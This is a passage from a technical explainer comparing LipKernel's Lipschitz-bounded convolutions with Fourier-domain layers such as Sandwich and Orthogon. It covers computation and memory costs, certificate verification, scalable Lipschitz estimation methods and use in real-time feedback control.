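| LipKernel | Under 1 ms | About 100 ms |
| Sandwich and Orthogon | About 10 ms | Over 10 s |

The Fourier layers were roughly 100 to 1,000 times slower, and their times rose steeply with the number of channels and the image size. Kernel size made little difference for any layer, which is expected for the Fourier layers because they pad the free kernel to the image size before transforming it.

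Pauli and colleagues translate the speed difference into sample rates of 100 Hz for LipKernel and 0.1 Hz for the Fourier layers, or 10 ms and 10 s per sample. The 10 s figure is the slow end of the Fourier range, but 10 ms is about ten times faster than LipKernel's slow end. Comparing the slow ends gives 10 Hz against 0.1 Hz. A full network would run at lower rates because it has several layers.

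### What storing the inverses would change

The weights are fixed after training, so a program can compute the inverses once and store them. The LipKernel paper does not say whether the timed Fourier layers did this. It lists computing inverses as part of the work of running Sandwich in the Fourier domain, which suggests that the layers did not.

The choice matters a lot, as the multiplications for one 32×32 image show:

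| Way of running the layer | 64 channels | 512 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 3×3 convolution (LipKernel) | 38 million | 2.4 billion |
| Fourier layer, inverses recomputed | About 580 million | About 290 billion |
| Orthogon, inverses stored | 10 million | 0.6 billion |
| Sandwich, inverses stored | 20 million | 1.2 billion |
| Full-image kernel as an ordinary convolution | 4.3 billion | 275 billion |

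If their inverses are recomputed, the Fourier layers need 15 times as many multiplications as LipKernel at 64 channels and 120 times as many at 512. If the inverses are stored, the layers need fewer multiplications than LipKernel. Sandwich can match Orthogon if the adjoining factors of neighbouring layers are multiplied in advance.

The number of multiplications is only a rough guide to running time, since software for short convolutions is highly optimised and Fourier transforms move a lot of data. Still, based on the count, much of the measured gap would probably disappear if the baselines stored their inverses. Converting layers after training is already common. The deel-lip library, for example, can turn a trained Lipschitz-bounded network into a regular one for faster inference.

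Converting Sandwich or Orthogon to an ordinary convolution does not help, because the resulting kernel covers the whole image. On a 32×32 image, this kernel requires 114 times as many multiplications as a 3×3 kernel, and the factor grows with the number of pixels.

Stored inverses also take up memory. With 64 channels, they take 18 MB for 32×32 images and about 830 MB for 224×224, while a 3×3 kernel takes 0.15 MB at any image size. LipKernel's memory advantage is therefore more certain than its speed advantage, but it does not hold against AOL layers or orthogonal layers with short kernels such as AOC, which also run as ordinary convolutions after training.

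Recomputing the inverses adds the most computation per input when inputs arrive one at a time, as they do in a controller. All images in a batch of 100 use the same inverses, so the extra computation per image falls by a factor of 100.

### Checking the built-in certificate

A LipKernel network needs no SDP after training, because the last pass through the formulas produces matrices $P_1$, $P_2$, $\Lambda$ and $X$ for every layer that satisfy the layer inequalities. To verify this, one can assemble each layer's matrix and test whether it is positive semidefinite. For a 64-channel layer, the matrix has 384 rows, and factorising it takes about 57 million multiplications, no more than convolving two images.

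The test needs a small margin against rounding, because the formula leaves some eigenvalues at exactly zero. One way to create the margin is to shrink the gain matrices slightly from layer to layer. Choose a small $\eta$, multiply the gain matrix behind layer $k$ by $(1-\eta)^k$, and multiply that layer's $P$ and $\Lambda$ by $(1-\eta)^{k-1}$. Each layer's matrix is then its old value times a constant, plus a positive multiple of $X$ in the lower right block. Since $F$ is positive definite, this makes the whole matrix positive definite. For $l$ layers, the certified bound rises from $\rho$ to

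$$\rho\,(1-\eta)^{-l/2}.$$

With $\eta=0.001$ and ten layers, that is an increase of 0.5%.

### How far separate estimation reaches

A network trained without a built-in Lipschitz bound needs a separate method, such as LipSDP, to estimate one. Wang and Manchester say LipSDP is practical only for networks with fewer than 10,000 neurons, but a single 64-channel layer on a 32×32 image has 65,536 outputs.

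State-space models such as the 2-D systems of Gramlich and colleagues describe convolutions independently of image size, but the solver still has to find large matrices. In their 2024 paper on general architectures, Pauli and colleagues call scaling SDP-based estimates to deep networks an open problem. They describe several approaches, including using faster solvers and exploiting the sparsity of the large matrix or the structure of convolutions. Their GLipSDP method combines the structure of convolutions with a recursion over the layers.

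A recursion can also avoid optimising all the gain matrices jointly by fixing them one after another, so no subproblem is larger than a layer. ECLipsE, which Yuezhu Xu and S. Sivaranjani introduced in 2024 for fully connected networks, works this way. One version solves a small SDP per layer, and a faster one replaces each SDP with a closed formula. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives a larger family of such formulas.

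For the cosine network, setting $\Lambda$ by a formula gives a looser Lipschitz bound than solving the SDP. The calculation works backwards from the last layer, which gives a gain matrix $X$ with eigenvalues 2 and 0. A simple rule that always works sets $\Lambda$ to the largest eigenvalue times the identity, here $2I$. The first layer's inequality then certifies $\rho=\sqrt2\approx1.41$, compared with 1 from the SDP and 2 from the norm product.

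LipKernel's sums offer a similar shortcut for trained convolutions. Starting from $X_0=I$, one can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the matrices $H$ and compute $P$ and $F$ for the given kernel, as in training.
2. Form $G=\widehat CF^{-1}\widehat C^\top$ with $\widehat C=\begin{bmatrix}C&D\end{bmatrix}$, and set $\Lambda=I/\|G\|$.
3. Pass $X=2\Lambda-\Lambda G\Lambda$ to the next layer. It is always positive definite.
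4. At the last layer, with weight matrix $W$, read off $\rho^2=\|WX^{-1}W^\top\|$.

The whole calculation takes about as much computation as one training step and needs no solver, but a poor choice of $H$ makes the bound loose. For the time-series kernel $(2/3,\,2/3)$ with $X_-=1$, $H=1$ bounds the amplification by $4/3$, which is exact, while $H=1/2$ gives 1.67. Gradient descent on $H$ could tighten the bound, and it could be stopped early because every $H$ gives a valid bound.

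### The largest networks so far

The sizes that researchers have reported differ by several orders of magnitude:

| Method | Largest reported network | Data |
|---|---|---|
| LipSDP | Fewer than 10,000 neurons | Fully connected networks |
| GLipSDP | Six convolutions and two fully connected layers, cut into five parts | Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| LipKernel | Two convolutions and two fully connected layers, about 214,000 weights | MNIST |
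| Sandwich | 48 million parameters | CIFAR-100; up to 39 million on Tiny-ImageNet |
| BRO | 68 million parameters | CIFAR-100; other versions on ImageNet |
| SLL | 1.1 billion parameters | Tiny-ImageNet |
| LipNeXt | Billions of parameters | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |

Nothing in the operation counts limits LipKernel to 214,000 weights. A 3×3 layer with 256 channels needs matrices of at most 768 rows without a stride and 1,536 with a stride of 2, which is routine for a graphics processor. In a deep network, the long chain of factorisations might lose numerical accuracy, and the two small MNIST networks do not test this.

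### Real-time control

Pauli and colleagues target robots, autonomous vehicles and automation systems. A controller that runs at 100 Hz has 10 ms for each cycle, including reading the sensors and moving the actuators. The time taken to run the neural network delays the feedback, which can make a control loop unstable even if the average throughput is high enough. Running neural networks can also take a significant share of the power in battery-powered robots, so a layer that needs less computation extends operating time.

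For small layers, LipKernel's measured times are under 1 ms, which fits into such a cycle. At the slow end of the measured range, a single layer takes ten cycles. The tests ran on a notebook, so they did not measure speed or power use on an embedded processor, though most such processors have dedicated hardware for short ordinary convolutions.

On time series, a one-dimensional layer can run directly as a state-space system, one sample at a time, which is an advantage the image timings don't measure. With 64 channels and $r=2$, this takes 12,288 multiplications per sample, or about 12 million per second at 1,000 samples per second. A Fourier layer generally has to reprocess a whole window for each new sample, and its circular padding treats the oldest sample as if it followed the newest.

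The state-space bound also holds however long the controller runs, so control engineers can use it directly in the small-gain theorem. If the rest of the loop amplifies differences by at most a factor $g$, the theorem guarantees stability when $\rho g<1$. A bound proved for a circular window of 32 samples is not enough to apply the theorem.
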